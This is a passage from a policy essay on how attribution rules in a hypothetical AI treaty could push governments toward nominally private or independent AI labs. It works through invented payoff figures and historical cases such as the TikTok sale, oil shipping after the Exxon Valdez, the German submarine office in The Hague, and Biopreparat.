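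Such a rule has two drawbacks. Courts need to know what proper monitoring looks like, and a firm that has done its duty doesn't pay for the harm that still occurs, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed system, in which firms face high penalties that are reduced, but not eliminated, if they police themselves. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, says that under any such system a firm should face lower expected penalties if it detects and reports crimes and cooperates with the authorities than if it does not.

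The problem may be worse for governments than for firms. Whether an employer is liable usually depends on the employee's job, and monitoring affects only the chance that someone discovers the wrong. Under Article 8, a government's involvement in a training run can also help show that the run was an act of the state. Ordinary inspections should carry little of this risk, but if officials work inside a lab and send its engineers detailed advice on carrying out a run, their messages could look a lot like instructions.

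### The two perverse incentives

*Ensuring Responsibility* (Hathaway, Chertoff, Dominguez and colleagues, 2017) identifies two perverse incentives in the law on attribution. The paper is about states that support armed groups, but both incentives could apply to companies too.

A government can limit its liability by using proxies. A state is responsible for all its army's official acts, but for a rebel group's acts only if it controls the group closely enough. A government that wants something illegal done therefore has a reason to support a friendly group instead of sending its own troops.

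The leading example is the case Nicaragua brought against the United States in the 1980s over American support for the Contra rebels. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contras, chosen some of their targets, and given them a manual that suggested shooting civilians who tried to leave a town. The court still did not treat the Contras' crimes as American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the crimes took place.

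The other incentive is to withhold training. A government might want to teach an armed group to take prisoners instead of killing people who surrender. But training the group and supervising its prisons could become evidence of control, which might make the government responsible for crimes it had tried to prevent. So it might send weapons without providing training or supervision. For the same reason, a government might refuse to put safety engineers inside an AI company, or to take a board seat with a veto over dangerous training runs.

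The Nicaragua case is good evidence for the first incentive, but it weakens the second. Arming the Contras and choosing their targets did not amount to effective control, so teaching them the laws of war is very unlikely to have done so. Hathaway and colleagues think the worry is greatest under the overall control test, which the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used. Under that test, a state can be responsible for an organised military group if it finances and equips the group and helps to plan its operations, even without giving specific orders. But a court might well not apply the test to a software company, because it was made for military groups.

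The second incentive could still matter, because a government can't be sure which test a future court will use, and its lawyers may advise caution. Hathaway and colleagues infer this incentive from the structure of the law and don't name a government that has withheld training because of it. They propose a defence for states that took proper care to prevent violations. The incentive would be stronger under an AI treaty that treated board seats or access to training records as signs of control.

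### An example with invented figures

Suppose a government can choose between three forms for its leading AI lab. A state lab is worth 10 units of value to the government. A nominally private lab, which has private owners on paper but is run by officials, is worth 9, because making it look independent takes some effort. An independent lab is worth 4, because the government can tax it and buy access to its models but can't direct its work.

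Moving from the state lab to the nominally private one is *nominal distancing*, which makes the developer private on paper while the government keeps control. Moving to the independent lab is *real distancing*, in which the government gives up control and can no longer supervise the lab from inside.

Each lab might carry out a forbidden training run that the government doesn't want. The chance is 5% for both the state lab and the nominally private lab, since the same officials supervise them, and 20% for the independent lab. If the run counts as the state's breach, the government loses 100 through sanctions and lost trust. A 5% risk of an attributed breach therefore means an average loss of 5, and a 20% risk means an average loss of 20.

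The example assumes that every forbidden run is discovered, that the government cares only about average outcomes, and that it can change the form of a lab for free. It also assumes that a run hurts the government only if the law attributes it to the state. That is unrealistic for the worst accidents, which would hurt the country whoever was legally responsible. The risk figures are also debatable, because a state lab racing a foreign rival might take more risks than a private lab worried about its customers.

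Without a treaty, the government would choose the state lab, which is worth the most. The table shows what each lab is worth under four rules, after subtracting the average cost of liability and of any supervision the rule requires.

| Rule | State lab | Nominally private lab | Independent lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership trigger | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Control trigger, proved with probability q | 5 | 9 − 5q | 4 |
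| Attribution of every breach on the territory | 5 | 4 | −16 |
| Due diligence for private labs | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Under the ownership trigger, the state is responsible only for a lab it formally owns. If the government gives up formal ownership, it loses 1 in convenience but avoids 5 in expected liability, so it has a clear incentive to do so. The same officials still run the lab, and the risk of a forbidden run remains 5%. Other countries no longer have a claim against the government, which therefore has less reason to reduce that risk.

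Under the control trigger, the nominally private lab also counts as the state's, but only if a complaining country can prove that officials control it. If the probability of proof is q, the expected liability is 5q. The lab is worth 9 − 5q, which is more than the state lab's 5 if q is below 0.8. In this example, a control trigger therefore prevents nominal distancing only if complainants can prove control at least four times out of five.

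That would be difficult under the general law. According to Hathaway and colleagues, the International Court of Justice found effective control in neither Nicaragua's case nor Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia, which it decided in 2007. In the Bosnian case, the court also declined to order Serbia to produce unredacted copies of some state documents. Both cases concerned armed groups, and an AI treaty could give inspectors much better access to evidence. But the treaty would need to improve greatly on the court's record to reach 80%.

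Posner and Sykes' adjustment for harm that is hard to trace would solve the problem in theory. If q were 0.5, the treaty could double the penalty to 200 whenever a complainant proved that the government controlled a nominally private lab. The expected cost would return to 5, that lab would be worth 4, and the government would keep the state lab.

Arlen's problem appears if closer supervision makes control easier to prove. Suppose officials keep some distance from the nominally private lab, so that q is 0.4. The expected cost of liability is then 2. If they supervised the lab more closely, the risk of a forbidden run might fall from 5% to 3%, but their emails and reports might raise q to 0.8. The expected cost would then rise to 2.4, even though the government would have prevented two out of every five forbidden runs.

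A higher penalty can also increase the risk of a forbidden run. Suppose complainants can always prove control, and the penalty for an attributed breach is 150 instead of 100. The state lab is then worth 2.5 and the nominally private lab 1.5, while the independent lab is still worth 4. The government therefore chooses the independent lab, and the risk of a forbidden run rises from 5% to 20%. With the other figures unchanged, the government makes this choice whenever the penalty is above 120.

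If the treaty attributes every breach on a state's territory to that state, neither kind of distancing protects it from liability. The nominally private lab is worth 4 to the government, slightly less than the state lab, because it carries the same liability and is less convenient. The independent lab is worth −16, so the government would rather close it or take it over. Supervision might not change that, since the lab would still be worth −3 even if spending 2 on supervision cut its risk of a breach to 5%. A country with many independent developers would have good reason to reject such a treaty.

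Under the due diligence rule, the state remains responsible for its own lab but only has to supervise private ones properly. Supervision costs 2 per lab, which leaves the nominally private lab worth 7 and the independent lab worth 2. For simplicity, the figures assume that supervision satisfies the duty without changing the risk, although in practice it should prevent some forbidden runs.

The nominally private lab is still the best choice, but its lead over the state lab is now 2, down from 4 under the ownership trigger. The government always loses 100 from a forbidden run at the state lab, but loses nothing from one at a private lab if it has supervised properly. Drafters could reduce this advantage by combining the duty with a control trigger. The nominally private lab would then be worth 7 − 5q, and nominal distancing would be worthwhile only if q were below 0.4.

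The government also has to believe that other countries would notice if it neglected its duty. Under the due diligence rule alone, not supervising an independent lab saves the government 2 but leads to an average loss of 20 if it is exposed, so supervision is worthwhile if the chance of exposure is above 10%. For the nominally private lab, the average loss is only 5, so the chance has to be above 40%.

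### When the government wants the breach

So far, we have assumed that the government would prefer to avoid the forbidden run. If it wants the run, for example because it hopes to get ahead of a rival, the breach is deliberate, and more supervision may simply help officials make sure that the lab completes the run in secret.

Suppose the run itself is worth 60 to the government, and the government again loses 100 if a breach is attributed to it. If a state lab carries out the run and other countries find out, the government loses 40, so it won't order the run. Under an ownership trigger, it could use a nominally private lab and keep the whole 60. This is *laundering*, the use of a formally private firm for development that the treaty forbids to the state. Under a control trigger, the run is worth 60 − 100q, where q is the chance that the breach is attributed to the government, so the government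 gains from laundering if q is below 0.6. If every breach on its territory were attributed to it, the government would lose 40 whichever lab it used.

A due diligence rule would work only if other countries could tell honest supervision from sham supervision. The government could spend 2 on inspectors ordered to find nothing. If other countries had a probability r of exposing this, the run would be worth 58 − 100r, and the government would go ahead if r were below 0.58.

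A government that wants the breach will also try to hide it, so we can no longer assume that every run will be detected. If other countries had only a 50% chance of detecting the run, its average cost would be 50 even under the broadest attribution rule, and the government would gain 10 by doing the run in its own state lab. No attribution rule can deter a deliberate breach if the chance of detection is too low.

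Posner and Sykes also see a limit to how well state responsibility can restrain leaders. Vicarious liability relies on someone above the wrongdoer who can stop them, and there may be nobody in that position when an authoritarian leader decides to break international law. They give Hitler's invasion of Poland as an example and suggest that individual criminal liability may be useful in such cases. In a democracy, the prospect of state responsibility might still encourage people to limit a leader's powers in advance, for instance by requiring the legislature to approve certain decisions.

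Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, found that governments using private hackers as proxies face a trade-off. More help from the government makes the hackers more effective, but also easier to connect to it. Skilled hackers who dislike the government need bribes or threats, while loyal but unskilled hackers need a lot of support. Canfil concludes that using hackers makes most sense when they are both loyal and skilled, because then the government needs only to avoid prosecuting or extraditing them. This is a much narrower set of cases than people often assume.

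There may be more cases in AI than in hacking where a government can rely on a private actor without directing or controlling it. Canfil notes that governments often have better hackers of their own, but many of the people who know how to train the most advanced AI models work for companies. A loyal developer with its own money and data centres would need little help with a forbidden training run. The government might only have to tell its inspectors to ignore the run, which would leave little evidence of direction or control. The government could still breach a duty to supervise the company.

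Other countries may also retaliate without proving attribution. Canfil points out that states have readily blamed suspected attackers without meeting the legal burden of proof, and that victims can respond with sanctions or their own cyber operations. The government would have no reason to order the run under any of these rules if suspicion alone were likely to cost it more than 60.

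## Whether broad attribution pushes governments into nominally private ownership

A broad attribution rule might change who owns an AI developer on paper without changing who runs it. In the invented example of the previous section, a government facing an ownership trigger did best by giving its lab private owners and leaving the same officials in charge. That result depended on the invented figures. For a real government to do the same, four things have to be true:

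- attribution is costly to the state;
- attribution depends on a trigger that the state can change;
- changing the trigger costs less than complying with the treaty;
- other states can't see through the change, or can't act on what they see.

### What attribution costs a government

Attribution harms a government only if its developer breaches the treaty. A government that is confident its developer will stay below the compute threshold can keep every share, whatever the attribution rule. It benefits from distancing itself from the developer only if it expects a breach, either because it doubts its own supervision or because it wants the prohibited training run to happen.

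Governments also have reason to distance themselves from labs only if a breach has consequences. Posner and Sykes assume that states fear these consequences, but only for the sake of argument, and the fear probably varies a lot between countries. A country that supplies much of the world's advanced technology, or buys a large share of its neighbours' exports, can expect other governments to hesitate before punishing it. Smaller countries have more to fear from sanctions, but few of them have a lab capable of a forbidden run. The pressure to distance may therefore be weakest in the countries that have such labs.

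A treaty could also attach routine burdens to attribution, for example by requiring more inspections of state developers than of private ones. Even a government that intended to comply would then have a reason to make its lab private.

### How easily a government can change the trigger

Ownership is the easiest trigger to change. A government can sell its shares and keep its influence through a veto, a large loan or a contract the company depends on. It may not need to sell anything. In China, both state-controlled China Telecom and private companies such as DeepSeek train models. If responsibility depended on ownership, the Chinese government could leave China Telecom as it is and give the next risky project to a private lab, and other countries watching for share sales would miss the change.

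Territory is much harder to change, although a developer can rent a data centre abroad. Control is somewhere in between, because a government that gives it up also loses its benefits.

Governments can also push for a narrower rule instead of restructuring the developer. A government that owns 40% of its national AI champion, for example, can insist during the negotiations that only majority ownership should count. This is easier than any reorganisation, so a government with a strong negotiating position would probably try it first.

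When a law defines control by a percentage, an owner can keep a stake just below it, as ByteDance did with TikTok's American business. An American law passed in 2024 required the Chinese company to give up control of that business or see the app banned. Under one of the law's tests, owners based in China had control if they held at least 20%. When the deal closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9%. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors took about 30%.

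The deal put a mostly American board in charge of the new company and made Oracle responsible for protecting American users' data. But TikTok's global business, which ByteDance owns, kept the app's US advertising and e-commerce operations, and the new company planned to retrain ByteDance's recommendation algorithm rather than build its own.

To guard against purely formal sales, the 2024 law also covered companies under ByteDance's direction or control and ruled out continued cooperation on the algorithm. However, it let the president decide whether a sale qualified, and President Trump, who wanted to keep TikTok available, approved the plan in September 2025. So a control test may achieve little if the person applying it wants the deal to go through. Under an AI treaty, rival governments would presumably do some of the judging, and they would have less reason to be lenient.

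The TikTok case involved a company trying to stop a foreign government from treating it as Chinese, not a government trying to avoid responsibility for a company, which is the concern here.

### The price of a change on paper

American oil shipping gives some idea of how easy formal changes can be. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the federal limits on what shipowners and operators could owe for a spill and let states set their own limits. All 23 coastal states had oil spill laws, and 20 placed no limit on companies' liability. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) describes many of the ways the industry reacted.

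Because the owner of the oil could be liable in some states, one trader offered to buy refiners' oil, own it during the voyage and sell it back on arrival. He wanted at least ten cents a barrel, at a time when refiners were paying more than $20 a barrel for the oil. A New York court later made such arrangements less attractive by holding a broker liable for cleaning up a spill even though the broker neither owned nor delivered the oil. The court said that liability under the state's law did not depend on title.

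Shipowners also changed operators on paper to put off stricter requirements for the certificates showing that an operator could pay for a spill. Operators with an old certificate could use it for up to three years before meeting those requirements. Changing a ship's operator let the owner apply again under the old rules and gain another three years. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 new applications a month, but it received 276 in November 1994 and 615 in December. A single application could cover a whole fleet.

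Shipowners can also put each tanker in its own company, so that someone harmed by a spill can claim only against that company's assets. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, according to figures quoted in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997). Most of that period came before the Oil Pollution Act, so the law can't explain the whole rise.

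For an AI developer, the legal fees would also be small compared with the cost of a large training run. The main difficulties of a nominal change in ownership would be political. A government would have to trust the private owners it chose, explain the sale at home and hide the real arrangement. If attribution depended on ownership alone, it wouldn't need to hide anything. Other states could know that officials still ran the lab, but the lab's conduct would not be attributable to the state, so they would be unable to act on the change under the treaty.

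### Whether liability makes firms let go of risky work

These examples concern paperwork. Economists have also studied whether firms respond to higher liability by handing over the risky work itself, which is closer to real distancing.

The best-known evidence that large companies leave the most dangerous stages of production to small ones to avoid liability is Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. Diseases caused by exposure at work can take decades to appear, and by then a small company may have closed or have too little money to pay compensation. Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980, when potential liability to workers rose sharply. According to van ’t Veld and colleagues, they measured an industry's danger by how often workers came into contact with known or suspected carcinogens.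 More small firms entered the more dangerous industries. Brooks quotes Ringleb and Wiggins' estimate that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20%.

That is a very large effect, but the cause is uncertain. Van 't Veld and colleagues show that small firms could have multiplied even if no large firm had handed over any work. A small firm that expects a serious accident would bankrupt it can charge less than a large competitor, because it wouldn't pay for all the harm. They think large firms also handed over work, because another study of the same data found more direct evidence that firms in hazardous industries had begun to carry out fewer stages of production themselves.

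Other studies give less support to the distancing argument. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states' toxic waste laws to study the effects of holding polluters liable without proof of fault. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. *Growing Out of Trouble* looked at companies whose workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens. These companies, especially those with weak finances, tended to grow by buying large, unrelated businesses. Lawyers also disagreed about whether American companies were increasingly arranging their affairs so that accident victims could not collect from them. Schwarcz writes in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* that James White, an early critic of this claim, argued that the data showed no such increase.

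*Accidents Waiting to Happen* also found that liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe overall, even though small firms were partly sheltered from it. A rule can therefore work even if it leads to some distancing. An attribution rule might still be worth having if it led one government in five to hide its lab behind private owners but made the other four more careful.

### Why the oil companies took their ships back

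Oil shipping seemed likely to follow Ringleb and Wiggins' pattern after the 1990 act. Industry lobbyists predicted that responsible companies would stop carrying oil to the United States and leave the trade to poorly maintained ships whose owners had few assets. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar worry when he signed the act.

Brooks checked this prediction using US Army Corps of Engineers records of domestic crude oil shipments by about 20 of the largest oil companies. Their share stayed between 27% and 29% from 1982 to 1989, then jumped to 62.2% in 1990 and reached 66.7% in 1996. The amount they carried rose from 52.4 million tons in 1989 to 109.5 million in 1990, although total domestic shipments were falling.

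Britain, which didn't change its liability rules in this way, provides a rough comparison. The major companies' domestic tanker shipments there rose by 12% between 1989 and 1990 and fell back the following year. In the United States they rose by 114% and stayed high.

The speed of the American change is a little suspicious. Bush signed the act in August 1990, so the new federal rules applied for only part of the year in which the companies' share doubled. Their share of the American tanker fleet barely moved until 1992, then rose from about 31% to 42% by 1996. Brooks thinks the fleet changed later because ships are expensive to buy and sell. The companies may also have acted before the law passed, since they had already seen from the Exxon Valdez accident how much a spill could cost. Either way, they didn't quickly shift their oil to independent shippers.

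Brooks illustrates this with an example that uses invented figures. A company can do a risky job itself or hire a contractor that has only 500 in assets. An accident causes 1,000 of damage. Careful work costs 10 and carries a 1% risk of an accident, while careless work costs 2 and carries a 2% risk. The job is worth 100 if there is no accident and 0 if there is one.

If the company does the job itself, it works carefully and expects to make 79. If it hires the contractor, the two together expect to make 86, because the contractor works carelessly and can pay only about half of the damage, so the company hires the contractor. But suppose a court makes the company pay the rest with probability *q*. The expected profit from hiring then falls to 86 − 10*q*, and the company prefers to do the job itself once *q* is above 0.7.

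Now suppose an accident causes 2,000 of damage. The company expects to make 69 if it does the job itself and 86 − 30*q* if it hires the contractor, so it now does the job itself whenever *q* is above about 0.57. A higher penalty can therefore lead a company to keep risky work in-house, which Brooks thinks helps explain what the oil companies did.

With the same figures, if *q* is zero, doubling the damage increases the advantage of hiring the contractor from 7 to 17. The advantage grows whenever *q* is below 0.5. Harsher penalties therefore encourage distancing instead of deterring it unless the company is fairly likely to be held responsible for its contractor. Drafters of an AI treaty would be unwise to increase the sanctions for a breach before improving other countries' ability to prove who controls a lab.

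The oil companies had good reason to think that *q* was high. Some states had extended liability to the owners of the cargo, courts sometimes held companies responsible for contractors they controlled, and the public would blame a famous company for its oil whoever owned the ship. Brooks can't separate the effect of this risk from the effect of larger penalties, because both increased at about the same time. Chevron and ARCO also gave a simpler reason for carrying their own oil: they could manage the ships better themselves.

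But many of the companies also moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names that didn't mention the parent. Exxon Shipping became SeaRiver, and Texaco took its name off a fleet of 31 tankers. Exxon cited the new law as one reason for the change but denied that it was trying to avoid liability. So some companies increased their control over the dangerous work while making their connection to it less visible. This resembles nominal distancing, and it suggests that a government afraid of an accident would keep close control of its lab even if it changed the lab's legal form.

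### What each kind of distancing does to safety

Nominal distancing leaves the same officials in charge of the lab but gives them less reason to spend money on preventing a breach.

A 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, made it possible to measure this effect in chemicals and other polluting industries. The case concerned Superfund, the law that makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, some federal courts had made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court rejected both tests. It held that, unless the parent had abused the corporate form, it was liable only if it had operated the polluting facility itself. A parent could still appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budgets and set its general policies without becoming liable.

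Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories in places where the decision gave parent companies more protection with factories in places where courts already used a narrow test. They used emissions reports from 1994 to 2003 covering 6,953 parent companies, averaging 2.8 factories each. They also compared factories with the same parent and emissions of the same chemicals, so that changes affecting a whole company or a particular chemical wouldn't distort the result.

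Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5% to 9%. The factories took 15% to 17% fewer measures to reduce pollution by changing their production processes, for instance by modifying equipment, but didn't produce more or employ more people. Pollution didn't rise at factories without a parent company, which the decision didn't affect. Akey and Appel also found that the increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial health, which were most likely to leave a parent with the bill.

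This is the best evidence in these studies that nominal distancing would harm safety, because the parents kept their power over the subsidiaries and lost only some of the liability. The study can't show whether governments would reorganise, since the court changed the liability rule without the companies having to reorganise. The change in pollution was also modest, perhaps because factories still had to obey other environmental laws. An AI lab would also have to obey its own country's laws, but a government that wanted to spend less on safety could relax them. A very dangerous model could do more damage than any developer could pay for, so every AI lab is in some ways like a subsidiary that can't pay for the damage it causes.

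The effects are less predictable when a government really gives up control of a lab. It can't supervise the lab from inside, but it can't order a forbidden run either, and it may regulate more strictly once it has no financial interest in the lab. The result depends largely on whether outside inspection replaces the supervision officials used to provide. Some oil companies that continued to use independent ships, for example, set up elaborate and expensive inspection schemes.

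Tankers and barges spilled much less oil in American waters while the major oil companies were taking over more of the shipping. They spilled at least 1.9 million gallons every year in the 1980s and at most 1.4 million in any year from 1991 to 1996. The figures don't show how much direct control by the oil companies contributed to the drop, because the 1990 act also required double hulls in new tankers and led to closer monitoring of ships.

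### When the trigger is control

A treaty can make states responsible for the AI developers they control, even if those developers are nominally private. This answers the concern about nominal distancing fairly well, provided that other states can prove control. But a government can still escape responsibility by actually giving up control, and in doing so it may also give up powers that protect the public.

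English housing associations are an example. They are mostly non-profit landlords that let homes at low rents, and the government doesn't own them. In October 2015 the Office for National Statistics, which decides which British bodies belong to the public sector, classed them as public because it judged that the government controlled them. Among other things, they needed official consent to sell social housing or reorganise themselves. The decision added about £60 billion to measured public debt without any new borrowing.

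Ministers said openly that they wanted the associations back in the private sector. Parliament abolished the need for these consents and limited the regulator's power to appoint managers. Further rules in 2017 reduced local councils' influence on the associations' boards, and that November the statisticians classed the associations as private again. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland later changed their laws for the same purpose.

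The government responded to a control trigger by giving up real powers within about two years, and it did so to improve a statistic. No foreign country had threatened sanctions. It gave up mainly the powers that affected the classification, and kept a regulator and a great deal of influence over rents. The ministers were also sympathetic to deregulation, so they may not have valued the powers they gave up.

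A government might make similar choices about an AI developer. The powers most likely to count as control would include approving individual training runs, appointing managers and issuing detailed technical instructions. Several of these powers also help prevent accidents. If state responsibility depended on control, a government could stop using them and still keep its subsidies, contracts and friendly relations with the company's owners.

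Brooks describes an American case that gives companies a reason to withhold safety advice, much as Hathaway and colleagues feared that states would withhold training. In *Jackson v. Standard Oil* (1972), a court found enough evidence of control for a claim against the oil company over a contractor's negligence, largely because Standard Oil had given the contractor safety manuals. A cautious lawyer might advise against sending any. Whether a control trigger makes AI labs safer therefore depends on which facts count as control. If safety advice counts, a control trigger could do more harm than an ownership trigger.

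### Whether governments would behave like companies

The studies of companies may overstate how willing governments would be to give up ownership of an AI developer. A chemical company can leave a dangerous process to a supplier and still buy the product it needs. A government that values AI for its military or intelligence services may not be able to get what it needs from an independent company, especially if it wants secrecy and the power to decide what the lab does next. The American government has also been seeking stakes in AI companies, which suggests that it has no strong wish to keep its distance, although no treaty gives it a reason to do so.

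This is a good objection to the idea that governments would really distance themselves from their labs. It is much weaker against nominal distancing, which lets a government keep most of what it values. A government that cares a great deal about controlling its lab has a particular reason to choose nominal distancing, since it wants to avoid responsibility without losing control.

Ownership patterns under existing law don't show whether broad attribution would push governments into nominally private ownership. *Attribution in International Law* (Boon, 2024) describes two opposite trends. Governments have handed public functions such as running prisons to private companies, which reduces their control and their potential responsibility. But power has also become more concentrated in state-owned enterprises, some of which invest around the world. The growth of these enterprises is only weak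 evidence that fear of attribution doesn't strongly influence ownership, because ownership doesn't trigger attribution under the general law, so governments have had little reason to sell. Trade and investment lawyers have long dealt with disputes over when a state enterprise counts as the state, but under rules that serve other purposes.

Companies and governments also avoid liability in different ways. The small firms in Ringleb and Wiggins' study were useful because they could go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid. A government only needs its AI developer's conduct not to count as the government's own. That may be easier to arrange, because the developer doesn't have to be short of money.

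Rival states, however, can retaliate without proving attribution, whereas an accident victim normally has to accept a court's ruling that a parent company isn't liable. If rivals think the government still runs the lab, the government may gain very little from making it nominally private. The threat of retaliation is most credible when the rivals are powerful and already watching the lab closely, as the United States and China watch each other's leading developers.

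All four conditions are therefore most likely to hold under an ownership trigger, when a government expects a breach, fears formal sanctions and thinks its rivals will respect the legal form. Outsiders could look for signs of this before the treaty took effect. A government preparing to distance itself from a lab on paper would probably sell its shares to friendly investors shortly before the deadline but keep a veto or the right to appoint the lab's managers. Shipowners similarly hurried to change their operators in late 1994.

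## Whether narrow attribution lets states run prohibited development through firms

Under a narrow attribution rule, a government may not need to change who owns its AI developers. It can keep its own laboratories within the treaty's limits and let a friendly company carry out the forbidden training run. In the invented example, the government was better off doing this whenever other countries had less than a 60% chance of attributing the run to it. A real government would face obstacles that the example left out.

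To run prohibited development through a company, a state must first want what the treaty forbids. This is plausible, because a government may join a treaty mainly to hold back its rivals. The state also needs a company that can do the work without provable instructions. The company's separate status must spare the state at least some of the consequences, since otherwise it might as well use a state laboratory. The company must also keep quiet and share the results.

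The general law seems to make parts of this fairly easy. Like Hathaway and colleagues, Eatwell (2019) argues in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* that states can avoid direct responsibility by keeping their proxies at arm's length. Avoiding responsibility this way is at odds with the purpose of the rules on control. Diakonia's guide to humanitarian law, *For whose actions is the state responsible?*, says these rules exist to stop states from outsourcing illegal tasks to people who don't officially work for them.

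Both works are about violence in wartime or by armed groups. Governments have also used companies and civilian bodies to evade arms control treaties, and that problem is closer to the one an AI treaty would face.

### Hiding the work or disowning it

A company can help a government break a treaty by hiding the work, by giving the government an excuse to keep inspectors out, or by letting it claim that only the company acted. These problems have different remedies, though people often call them all deniability.

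A state can use a company to hide prohibited work or to avoid responsibility for it. If every fact about the project became public, a company that only hid the work would no longer help, because the state would plainly be in breach. A company that protects the state from responsibility would be as useful as before, because the government could admit that the training run took place, and even that it was pleased about it, and still maintain that the run was not an act of the state.

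A broader attribution rule would help in that situation. It would also help if other countries knew about the run but couldn't prove who had ordered it, because they would have less to prove. It would not help with a laboratory that nobody had found.

### A submarine office in The Hague

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines. The German naval command planned to build and test boats in other countries to keep up with the technology, according to RealClearHistory's *Development of WW II U-Boats and How Crews Were Trained* (2017). From 1922 it could do so through Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), a Dutch engineering company based in The Hague with capital from three German shipyards.

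Apart from its address, IvS was German in almost every respect, and German historians call it a *Tarnorganisation*, or camouflage organisation. Its chief engineer, Hans Techel, had led submarine design at the Krupp shipyard since 1907, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare. The naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island describes IvS as a dummy company funded by the German navy, and names Karl Bartenbach, a former German naval officer, as one of its main administrators. IvS worked with Turkey, Spain and the Soviet Union, and then designed the first warships built in independent Finland.

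The disguise hid the navy's funding, but basing the firm in the Netherlands probably mattered more. Article 191 of the treaty forbade the construction or acquisition of submarines "in Germany", even for commercial purposes. It didn't mention design, and it didn't clearly cover a boat that a Finnish yard built for the Finnish navy. Allied inspectors could go anywhere on German territory but had no powers in the Netherlands.

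None of this depended on treating IvS as separate from the German state. The navy had found a gap in the treaty. Article 191 applied only in Germany, and would have done so even if the Allies had regarded the company as a branch of the navy.

Attribution could have mattered under another clause, Article 179, which barred Germany from sending naval missions abroad. Engineers working for a private Dutch company were not obviously a naval mission, though they might have been if the navy had employed them. But the histories of IvS describe the navy as trying to preserve its expertise in secret, not as preparing a legal defence.

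IvS also shows how a company can stay loyal without close supervision. The work served the shipyards' own interests by keeping their designers together and bringing in foreign orders. Germany gained more from what those designers learned than from any single boat. Boats that IvS designed for Spain and Finland became the models for two of the first new German types.

In the end Germany didn't need a legal excuse, because it renounced the treaty's military limits in March 1935 and Britain agreed in June to let it have submarines again. The German navy commissioned its first new U-boat less than two weeks later.

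### A civilian front for Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, and at about the same time it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on vaccines and other civilian products.

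In reality, the defence ministry funded Biopreparat's secret weapons work, and generals ran the organisation. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox.

The Soviet state owned practically all industry, and Biopreparat was never even nominally private. The state disguised Biopreparat's weapons work as civilian, but did not pretend that someone else was responsible for it. Anyone who knew what the institutes were doing would have held the Soviet Union in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention also requires each member to prohibit and prevent such work anywhere on its territory, which would have covered even a real private company.

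The civilian front therefore hid the work by giving the institutes an innocent reason to buy fermenters, recruit biologists and attend foreign conferences. The convention had no inspectors, so the institutes didn't need the front as an excuse to turn them away.

Later, the civilian label made Biopreparat easier to inspect. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, although their hosts limited what they could see. In September 1992 Russia agreed to further visits and opened its non-military sites first, while the defence ministry's own biological laboratories stayed closed.

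The secret lasted for about 15 years, a long time for such a large organisation, until senior insiders revealed it. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but badly underestimated its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in much more detail.

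Even then, the Soviet Union suffered few consequences. The British and American governments raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev largely in private, because they didn't want to weaken him while the Cold War was ending. This was a political choice that no attribution rule would have changed.

### The watch factory in Tehran

The Tehran workshop of a company called Kalaye Electric was Iran's main site for centrifuge research between 1997 and 2002. Centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations or, at much higher levels, for bombs. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iranian weapons programmes, describes the company as subordinate to Iran's atomic energy organisation and reports that its owners had registered it as a watch factory. Its name means "electric goods", and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005) suggests that the name was part of the disguise.

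An Iranian opposition group publicly named the workshop in February 2003. That month, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, asked to visit and take environmental samples. Inspectors collect these by wiping surfaces, which can pick up microscopic particles of uranium. Iran at first refused the request. It admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but said that it had never used nuclear material there.

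When Iran turned the inspectors away from the company's workshop, it argued that it had to accept such visits and sampling only under an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Iran had not brought one into force. This argument, reported in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of three reports that the agency issued that year, did not depend on the workshop belonging to a company. The agency itself accepted that Iran had no duty to declare a workshop that only made centrifuge parts.

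In June the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, again opposed sampling at the workshop, arguing that it was "a non-nuclear location" (Acronym Institute, *IAEA Increases Pressure On Iran Over Nuclear Inspections*, 2003). A few days earlier, the American ambassador to the IAEA had asked why Iran wouldn't allow sampling if its account was true. The dispute was about what the workshop did and what Iran had agreed to, and had little to do with who owned the company.

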